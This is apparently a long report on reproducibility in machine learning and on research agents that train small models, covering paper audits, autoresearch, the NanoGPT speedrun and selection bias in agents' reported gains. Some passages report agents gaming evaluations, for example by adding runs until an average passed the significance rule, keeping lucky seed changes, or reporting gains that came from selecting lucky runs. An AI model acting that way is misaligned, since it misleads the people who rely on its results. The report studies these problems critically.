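Some results are wrong even though anyone can reproduce them. A common reason is leakage, which happens when information from the test data gets into training. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields that use machine learning. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat a much older statistical method. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

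Suppose a researcher trains a model to detect a disease using ten scans from each of 1,000 patients, with a random 80% of the scans in the training set and the rest in the test set. For any test scan, the chance that the same patient's other nine scans are all in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, so practically every patient in the test set is also in the training set. A large model may learn to recognise individual patients, perhaps by the shape of their ribs, and memorise which are ill. A simpler model can't do this. The results might be as follows.

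| | Random split of scans | No patient in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 95% | 70% |
| Simple model | 75% | 75% |

The large model leads by 20 points on the faulty split but trails by five on new patients, who are the ones that matter. Rerunning the code gives about 95% every time, with the same seed or with a hundred new ones, so a reproduction would succeed even though the conclusion is wrong. To find the error, someone has to notice that the data is split by scan and understand why that is a mistake.

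In language models, leakage usually means that test questions appear in the training text, as with SWE-bench Verified. A program can search for exact copies, but it can easily miss a reworded question or a forum post that discusses the answer.

### Audits of papers from 2025 and 2026

Most authors now release code, but it is often incomplete. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent had code to inspect for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies. Most involved missing code or a method that differed from the paper's description. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it tried to trace. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies and judged 10% wrong or trivial, so most of the agent's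 reports seem sound.

An audit that runs the code is stricter. The start-up SAI, co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at another leading conference, ICML 2026, from nearly 24,000 submissions. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI completed reproduction attempts on 105 of the papers. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, and more than 40% in 34.

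The claims that SAI did not reproduce are not necessarily false. SAI reproduced 28–30% of the median paper's claims, or 42–50% when it excluded experiments that it never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows that failed runs often have innocent explanations. Before a small conference, STAI-X, published its papers, an agent tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures from 36 of them. Authors had filled in a form listing the command for each result and anything that might prevent a full rerun, such as private data or very long training. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Three of the 48 successful checks did give a reason to contact them. A script can succeed without running the experiment, for example by printing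 numbers that the authors saved earlier.

After human review, the conference raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors, who fixed code, supplied missing material or explained what their code was meant to do. The reviewers closed all 20 issues, though in some cases nobody confirmed a full reproduction. As in Raff's study, authors could often supply what was missing when asked.

### Which causes are digital

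Pineau and colleagues list many of the usual causes of failure, and the recent audits add examples.

| Cause | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code, data or models | Human | One ICML paper reports scores from a judge model that is not in its code |
| Unstated or wrongly stated settings | Human | A paper advertised training 0.77% of a model's weights, but the released version had trained 6.31% |
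| Leakage | Human | Scans from one patient are in both the training and test sets |
| Poorly tuned baselines | Human | Researchers tune the new method carefully and leave the old one on default settings |
| Selective reporting | Human | Researchers try many changes and publish the one that worked |
| Unaffordable compute | Economic | A full rerun would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of SAI's 105 papers |
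| Software or hardware that changes | Digital | Four ICML papers depend on models that are no longer available |
| Seed noise and rounding | Digital | The right experiment gives a slightly different number |

Most of the digital causes have technical fixes. Researchers can record their software versions, use models with public weights, and report how much results vary across random seeds. The human causes could occur in any laboratory, and cheap experiments make some of them worse.

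Selective reporting can make a useless change look like a reproducible improvement. If a researcher tests 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A chemist may need months for 20 experiments, but an agent can finish 20 short training runs in under two hours. If the researcher publishes only the lucky change, anyone who repeats it with the same seed will probably see the same improvement.

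Poorly tuned baselines are just as hard to detect by rerunning code. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. In the smallest models that Lourie and colleagues studied, four random combinations of settings had a 28% chance of including one close to the best, while 64 had a 99% chance. If a researcher tries 64 combinations for the new method and four for a baseline that is equally hard to tune, the new method can score higher even if the two are equally good, and rerunning the code will reproduce both scores.

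Published mistakes often go uncorrected. *Position* (2025), an essay about machine learning conferences, argues that they have no robust way to correct published errors and proposes a separate track for refutations. Reproduction has gained some status since then. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is now an official part of NeurIPS, according to its announcement *MLRC 2026* (2026). The challenge accepted 16 papers this year.

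### How well agents reproduce papers

Agents are very good at running code that already works. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent software, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The same model scored 78% with Anthropic's coding tool, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code*. The organisers then corrected grading errors, which raised the score to about 95%, and announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The first score therefore badly understated what the model could do, because more than half of the shortfall came from the agent software and the grading.

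CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results the organisers could reproduce. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers with different amounts of released material. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce the published number from the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim, within a set tolerance. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost.

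| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 5 (15%) |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents did not run out of resources. The most common mistake was to write a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Some failures came from the computing environment. For example, several software packages had no version for the test machines' processors. One agent gave up on such papers, while a stronger one rebuilt a missing package from source.

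In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with, so they can't tell whether the cause was a subtle mistake by the agent, the seed or hardware, or an error in the paper.

Agents have a harder time when they must write all the code themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could replicate 20 ICML papers from 2024 without the original code. The papers' authors helped to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, and an agent's score is the weighted share it meets. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The agents also seem to have stopped early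 here, since their programs could run for up to 12 hours but took five and a half minutes on average.

Those models are about two years old, and newer agents are much better at long programming tasks. Practice on replication also seems to help. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday that was trained on a large set of replication tasks, with an automatic judge providing the reward. Faraday has only 27 billion weights, but it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen in training.

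### Reproducing a series of records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, avoid the difficulty of judging a whole paper by using a contest. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovers:

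**fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)**

If the old record is 300 seconds, the new one is 240 and the agent's program takes 285, the agent has recovered 15 of the 60 seconds saved, or 25%. An agent that finds a better idea than the human contestants can score above 100%, and one that makes the program slower scores below zero.

The agent either gets no hints and has to discover an improvement itself, or gets a description of the human solution as pseudocode (an outline of the program), ordinary prose, a short paper, or some combination of these. Agents based on models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, struggled to match the next record even with detailed hints, which means they often could not turn a correct description of a working idea into a working program.

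Today's models would probably do much better, since agents have quickly improved at speeding up a small training program, a related task that Clark cites. But that task tests skill at optimizing programs, not at following someone else's description.

The human records themselves were easy to reproduce. When Zhao and colleagues reran the original programs on their own machines, they got nearly identical training times. Every contestant had published a complete training script and used the same data, target and type of hardware. The experiments in ordinary papers are just as digital, but researchers rarely prepare them this carefully for someone else to run.

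### Comparison with other sciences

Replication rates in psychology and cancer biology are not directly comparable with those in machine learning. In a project published in 2015, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants. Nearly all the original studies found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. The project tested whether findings held for different people, whereas Raff mostly tested whether new code gave the published results. Narang and colleagues' study is a closer parallel because it tested whether improvements held in a new setting, but it covered only one architecture.

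The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50. Like Raff, the team faced missing details and unhelpful authors, but it also had to obtain cells and chemicals and make the procedures work.

The social sciences offer a better comparison, because researchers there can also rerun an analysis on the original data. According to BITSS's *Research-grade AI*, the SCORE project sampled 600 social science papers and could test 143. It reproduced 74% of those at least approximately and 54% precisely, compared with 41% for the best agent in *RECLAIM* when given code, data and weights. But the machine learning experiments are often more complicated to set up, and stronger agents might have closed much of the gap.

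Material is more often available in machine learning. SCORE could test only 24% of its sample, often because the data were missing. Salunkhe and colleagues, using software, found released code and data for 77% of the 687 NeurIPS papers that the software could fully classify. Digital materials have made it possible to attempt far more reproductions, though many fail.

### What cheap reproduction could change

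Checking other people's work has usually been too slow to be worth a researcher's time, but agents are changing this. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face invited people to point their coding agents at ICML papers and publish a log of what happened. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. For comparison, the NeurIPS volunteers in 2019 produced 84 reviewed reports.

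An automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). In 23%, somebody had contradicted or disputed at least one claim. Some of the errors were real, including a flawed theorem and a program that used a different loss function from the paper's. Several authors have begun corrections.

However, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers withdrew a finding because the agent had compared running times in different units. Reproductions that are easy to run therefore still need to be checked, and people do much of that checking.

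The cost of an audit depends on how much of the paper it checks. SAI estimates that fully rerunning an ICML paper costs about $8,900 at the median. Attempts in *RECLAIM* cost much less, at $12 on average or $66 per successful reproduction, because the benchmark picks small experiments and the agents often stop early. For many papers, a small experiment is enough to reveal missing files or code that doesn't match the paper's description.

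Conferences could run such checks before publication, while authors still remember what they did and have a reason to fix any mistakes. STAI-X already does this and leaves a paper out of its proceedings until the issues are resolved. Rerunning the most expensive of SAI's papers in full would cost nearly $2.2 million. An agent could inspect that paper's code and repeat its smaller experiments for very little, but somebody would still have to pay for the large ones.

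## Trials of research agents on small training tasks

Reproducing a paper shows whether an agent can carry out someone else's plan. Since March 2026, several groups have given agents a small model, a score to improve and GPU time, and let them choose the experiments.

### How autoresearch works

The best-known set-up is autoresearch, which Karpathy released in March 2026. The agent edits a training program of about 630 lines, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if validation loss falls. It records its edits in the project's version history, so it can easily undo any that fail.

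The agent is not allowed to edit the evaluation code, because it could then lower the score just by changing how the score is measured. The time limit affects which model size is best, since a larger model learns more from each token but processes fewer tokens in five minutes.

The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces Karpathy's chart of one session, with 83 experiments and 15 kept versions, including the starting one. The first change the agent kept was to halve the batch to about 262,000 tokens, which allows more steps in the same time. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that nanochat's 26-layer model does better with a batch twice the usual size. Both findings can be right, because the best batch size depends on model size and run length. But using the smaller batch to train the larger model would probably have made it worse.

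*Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026) describes running the same loop with 16 GPUs. In an online discussion of it, a reader similarly objected that some changes speed up early learning but limit how good the model eventually becomes, and that this limit can't be seen in a five-minute run.

### A change of seed

The last improvement on Karpathy's chart was spurious, because the agent had changed only the random seed. A commenter on a Hacker News post by simonpure noticed the label, "random seed 42 -> 137". The new seed gave a lower loss, so the agent kept it, as its instructions required.

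A new random seed beats an old one about half the time. An agent that accepts any change with a lower loss can therefore keep up to half of the changes that have no real effect, though fewer once the score to beat is itself a lucky one. In a later session, Karpathy reported that two of the kept changes on the chart, seed 137 and a 5% warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training), did not help.

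That later session still lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a gain of 0.028. *AutoScientists* (2026), which gave the same kind of task to teams of agents, estimated from seven pairs of runs that the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Karpathy's total gain is 28 times that, so most of it must be real, but a single improvement of 0.001 could easily be luck. The agents in *AutoScientists* confirmed each change on several seeds and kept seven improvements from about 75 experiments.

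The noise also depends on the machine. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) reports 26 five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch on an Apple Mac mini, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.038, nearly 40 times as large. This is probably because the slower machine completes far fewer training steps in five minutes, although the paper did not test longer runs. The total gain from Karpathy's session would be less than one standard deviation on that machine. Anyone who copies the loop to new hardware therefore has to measure the noise again before trusting the changes it keeps.

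### Gains on a larger model

A private version of autoresearch supplied better evidence. As Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026), an agent ran about 700 experiments on a 12-layer model in two days and found about 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and the time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

This result is much larger than seed noise. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy ran the new recipe five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690. Seven runs of the old recipe had averaged 0.2571. If the spread was similar for both recipes, the difference is almost four times its standard error. The new model also trained on about 8% less text, which accounts for most of the time saved. Karpathy could have shortened training a little more, but the validation loss was already only just below the old recipe's.

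The comparison is good evidence that the 20 changes together help a model twice as deep, but it does not show which of them helped, or whether some were as ineffective as changing the seed to 137. Both models were also tiny by current standards. Karpathy expects leading companies to work the same way, with groups of agents tuning small models and people promoting the best ideas to larger ones. He calls the remaining difficulties "just engineering", although he accepts that real training systems are far more complex than 630 lines of code.

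### Tuning or research

Most of the changes on Karpathy's chart adjusted an existing number, such as a learning rate. Critics said this was hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings, which researchers automated years ago. One critic argued in the discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* that Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings, would have found most of the changes much faster.

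Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite the program in any way and learn from each experiment. He conceded that without more specific instructions it mostly does something like tuning. In the next round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the project behind the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent coded several changes to the architecture, some of which helped, including an extra connection between layers. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. A program that only searches over settings could not have made these architecture changes, but the ideas came from other people's work, and Karpathy had told the agent where to look.

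In the 16-GPU trial, the agent ran experiments in parallel and reached the same result as with one GPU in about an eighth of the time, but it used roughly twice as much GPU time in total. It could test a dozen combinations at once, instead of making one change and building on it. It also noticed that some of its GPUs were faster, and began to screen ideas on the slower ones and confirm them on the faster ones.

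Better choices may help more than extra GPUs. *Rehearse* (2026) repeated the whole loop five times for each version of the agent, running 100 experiments of 30 minutes each time. The table gives the average improvement in validation loss.

| How the agent chose experiments | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The ordinary loop | 7.1% |
| Proposed several ideas and ran the first | 6.9% |
| Proposed several and ran the one it predicted would do best | 8.4% |
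| The same, with a memory added | 10.7% |

Having more ideas helped only once the agent chose between them. The version with a memory beat the version without one on all five repeats. Its early lead came largely from trying a smaller batch size sooner. That advantage was specific to nanochat, and on two other tasks, where no single change mattered as much, the benefit appeared later.

### The speedrun and its significance rule

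The largest public trial of this kind is Prime Intellect's August 2026 study, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It uses a version of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants train the same 124-million-weight model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. Because the contest counts steps instead of seconds, a faster chip gives no advantage.

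Prime Intellect ran 153 trials with 18 AI models. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips and no internet access, and trials lasted up to eight days. The agents all started from a recipe that needs 3,290 training steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, but the only information the agents had about it was that a better method existed.

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed seeds. A program that the agent could not edit then accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. The seed noise behind the rule follows in three steps:

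1. The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141.
2. In a bell curve, one result in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard errors below the average. The standard error is therefore 0.00141 ÷ 3.09 = 0.000456.
3. The average of eight runs has a standard error of σ/√8, which gives

**σ = 0.000456 × √8 ≈ 0.0013**

This figure is in nats per token. At about four bytes per token, it equals roughly 0.0005 bits per byte, half the noise that *AutoScientists* measured.

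The rule makes false records rare but also rejects some real improvements. A recipe with a true average of 3.279 is good enough to win, yet it would usually fail. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's test. A weaker rule would accept more false records. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran the unchanged program of a similar benchmark 693 times. It estimates that a check with a single seed would credit about one in seven useless changes, even if it ignored any gain smaller than 64 steps.

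In Prime Intellect's earlier trials, agents exploited looser rules. Some kept adding runs until the average passed the test, so the rules now fix the number of runs and the seeds. In the August study, another AI model checked every agent hourly for cheating. Prime Intellect switched the checker off after hundreds of its reports had found no cheating.

### What separated the agents

Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record:

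**(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 81.7%**

The table compares it with some of the other models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
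| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the final figures are the best of several runs. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to luck. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text.

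The models mostly found the same ideas but differed in how they tested them. The instructions included a slightly high estimate of the seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also discovered that a rerun with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, and that this same-seed noise is much smaller than the seed noise. These agents could compare two recipes on one seed and detect smaller differences for the same computing time. Nobody had told them about this advantage of paired-seed comparisons. Pairing probably works better here than in most language-model experiments, because the architecture never changes and two recipes usually share their starting weights and data order.

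Runs in which agents measured the noise tended to score near the top. Measuring it carefully may have helped, but stronger models may also be more likely to do so.

Weaker models often rejected a whole group of ideas after one run with one seed, or attributed a bad result to an idea when a bug in their own code had caused it. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change, row normalization, in this way. Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds, and used eight runs only when a record seemed likely.

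The agents also revisited old results when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had tuned before. Kimi K3 removed two components of an earlier record because a new one had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made the model worse, and found some that helped when combined. Removing one component at a time would miss such interactions.

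Some agents also built small simulations before using the GPUs. The optimizer Muon reshapes each weight update with a formula that should bring certain numbers close to 1. Kimi K3 found that the usual coefficients leave those numbers between 0.68 and 1.13. It searched for better coefficients and found some that brought every number within a thousandth of 1. When it trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was 0.0021 higher than with the usual ones, and the agent took this as a reason to reject them. But if the two runs had different seeds, chance would often produce such a gap, since the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0018.

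### Familiar methods

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes all resembled published work, such as better scaling of the updates or averaging the weights near the end of training. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or only the nature of the speedrun.

In an earlier trial, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in spring, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus cut training to 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990 at the time. Both agents could read other contestants' public submissions and relied on them heavily. In one part of the trial, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting recipe.

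That trial was also less autonomous than its title suggests. People stepped in about 100 times, sometimes only to check on an agent and sometimes to restart it or enforce the rules. Claude spent a total of about 22 hours of its first session waiting for instructions, although it had been told to carry on. One of its most useful methods came from a submission that it read only after a restart. GPT-5.5 hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings. It also ended some runs before the learning rate had fallen, which was too early to judge a recipe's final loss.

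People also make most of their progress in the speedrun with borrowed ideas. METR classified the 77 records that contestants had set by March 2026 in the timed version of the contest. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and inventions 1.6. So an agent that only recombines known methods could do much of this work. But one of the inventions was Muon, which developers of much larger models later adopted. Inventions also became more common as contestants used up the ideas they could borrow, and a third of the records after January 2025 were based on one.

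This pattern matters for the figure of 81.7%, because the agents started from a recipe with many known improvements left to find and had probably read about most of them in training. Without internet access, they couldn't look up the latest submissions, but they could still use what they already knew. Other versions of the task give lower figures. Prime Intellect mentions Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Those agents had under three days, and differences in the models and rules may also have contributed to the lower figure.

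### What the agents' progress costs

METR also started agents from a much more advanced point, the 78th record, where the program already trained in under 86 seconds. It gave six agents up to five days and about $10,000 each, including GPU time, and compared their results with the cost of human work. Interviews with two experienced contestants suggested that a further 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

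It then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent. Suppose an agent makes the program 1% faster for $1,000 and then finds nothing more, while a person would need $2,500 for the same gain. The horizon is then $2,500, because a person would achieve more than the agent with any larger budget.

The six agents had horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from selecting lucky runs, and all of them disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thought the speedrun's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' changes.

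A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of about 1.2%. Experiments made up most of the cost, and the agents ran them wastefully, so better software could achieve the same gains more cheaply. It would probably not make the gains much larger, since the agents had largely stopped finding improvements. The cost estimate for humans is rough because it relies on two people's recollections. METR also tested the agents without human help, and a person who uses an agent for the easy gains and then takes over might do better than either would alone.

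### Skill at choosing experiments

In a speedrun, an agent can make up for poor choices with fast coding and many runs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure the choices alone. The AI model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes and runs the code. The eight open-ended research tasks are kept secret so that models can't train on them, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip.

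Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on eight tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be only slightly more efficient than the best experts, or more than four times as efficient. But the standard is demanding, because Opus 5.5 is compared with the best of at least two experts on each task.

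Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but improvement in their final scores has not accelerated in the same way. The two measures can differ because progress on a task usually slows down over time. If an expert scores 78 after 20 hours and 80 after 40, a model that reaches 80 in 20 hours is twice as efficient as the expert, though it is only two points ahead after 20 hours. Efficiency may matter more to a company with limited computing power, since it can answer more questions with the same chips.

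*TasteVal* is better evidence about research than a speedrun is, because its tasks are new and less like tuning. But it still gives the agent a problem and a score, so it doesn't test whether the agent can decide which problems deserve an experiment, as researchers also have to do.

### When people have to judge the goal

No program can compute the value of a research plan, so in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, and tested whether models prefer the same ones. The researchers first gave their scores separately, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs of proposals where they felt strongly about their judgement.

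Even after this selection, people agreed with each other on an estimated 77% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5, the model that had come closest to the human record in the speedrun, agreed with them on 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It was clearly worse than the human researchers at predicting what other researchers would prefer.

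A model with a low score may still have good judgement, because the researchers could be wrong about which proposals would work. Testing this would mean carrying out both projects in each pair and deciding which taught more, and researchers might disagree about that too. An agent in the speedrun can correct a bad choice within minutes, when it sees the next loss, but an agent that plans safety research gets no such feedback. So far, its preferences match those of experienced researchers much less closely than the researchers' preferences match each other.

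Anthropic's agents that tried to reduce sycophancy had an easier task in this respect. Someone had already chosen the problem, and an ordinary test could show whether the model still flattered its users. Much alignment research could take this form once people have agreed on a test. The agents would then face the same questions as in the speedrun, whether a gain is just noise and whether it carries over to larger models. They would also face the harder question of whether the test measures what people care about.

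## Audits of the findings that research agents report

An agent that runs a hundred experiments overnight will usually report the best one. If the results are noisy, the best one tends to look better than it is, because it came first partly by luck. Both this bias and selective reporting get worse when experiments are easy to run.

### The best of many results

Suppose an agent makes 100 different changes to a recipe, none of which has any effect, and trains each version once. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, uses a standard approximation for how far the luckiest of N results lies from the average, in standard deviations:

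**K(N) = 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))**

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of results below it. For N = 100, the two points are 2.33 and 2.68, so K is 2.53. The best change will therefore appear about 2.53 × 0.002 = 0.005 bits per byte better than the original recipe, even though it is no better.

| Useless changes tried | Apparent gain of the best, one run each | Apparent gain, average of eight runs each |
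|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0023 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.0027 |

The illusion grows slowly with the number of changes tested. Going from 100 to 10,000 increases it by only about half, while averaging eight runs per change cuts it by nearly two thirds. Running each experiment only once is therefore more of a danger than running many experiments.

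### A loop that keeps every winner

A keep-if-better loop, such as autoresearch, keeps changes in the program that scored better only by luck. If none of the changes has any effect, the first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original run, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on. Over 100 changes these chances add up to 4.2, so the agent will log about four improvements that, like autoresearch's change of seed, are due only to chance.

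The loop makes two other kinds of mistake. Early on, a change that really raises the loss by 0.001 still beats the original in 36% of single-run comparisons. The lucky result doesn't carry over to the next training run, but the harmful change stays in the program. Later, the record score owes so much to luck that a change that really lowers the loss by 0.001 will beat it only a few per cent of the time, so the agent discards most such changes.

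Keeping only changes that immediately improve results may also affect what an agent tries. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent through about 100 changes to an image classifier, which took ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea produced roughly 80% of the gain on a set of small photographs, and dozens of later ideas achieved little. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's preference for small, safe changes mainly to this rule, though they studied only one run. The rule would certainly have excluded the pairs of changes that Claude Fable 5 found in the speedrun, because each change in a pair was harmful alone.

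### Reusing one validation set

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds can't remove all the luck, because every run is scored on the same validation set. A change may happen to suit those particular documents or questions, and it will then look good with any seed.

The problem gets worse when an agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. For example, an agent might submit 101 sets of random guesses on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and be told only whether each set scored above 50%. The best single set will score about 54%. If the agent instead reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes the majority answer to each question, it will score about 60% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. Real agents unintentionally do something similar when they combine many changes that each scored slightly better on the same data.

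In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often automated searches accept false improvements. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. The researchers counted an accepted change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 other examples. The table covers three rules for accepting changes, with 30 searches for each combination of rule and validation set size.

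| Rule | False changes, 2,000 examples | True gain (points) | False changes, 10,000 examples | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the round's best if it beats the current program | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 |
| Divide a 5% error chance equally among all possible tests | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 |
| REUSE, the team's method | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 |

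With the loose rule, nearly a fifth of the accepted changes were useless or harmful, and a validation set five times as large barely helped. The final programs were still as good as REUSE's, but the agent's account of which changes had helped was unreliable. That matters to anyone who wants to learn from the search or apply one of the changes to another model.

Under REUSE, the agent learns only whether a change was accepted, not its score. Even these decisions reveal a little about the validation set, so the method accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current test. In the third round, after one acceptance from eight candidates, there are 2 × 8 = 16 such sequences. The threshold for acceptance rises as the search goes on, but for early tests it is much lower than under equal division. This is probably why REUSE found large gains that the stricter rule missed.

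Overfitting to a validation set is often milder than theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, think this is because successful methods are simple. They let one agent search for good models, then gave a fresh agent the training data and an extremely short description of the result. The fresh agent could match the original's performance, except when the researchers had deliberately caused overfitting. A description that short cannot record the quirks of one validation set, so the same procedure is also a convenient way to check an agent's claim.

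A larger gap appears on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data science competitions. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which agents submitted the program with the best validation score. Their medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted the program that scored best on the hidden test. The gap probably overstates the problem, because choosing the best test score in hindsight also rewards luck.

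### Trusting a program or trusting an idea

An agent tests a program, but people often want to know about the idea behind it. If the idea is to stop training when progress stalls, for example, a programmer still has to decide how often to check and how long to wait, and those choices affect the score.

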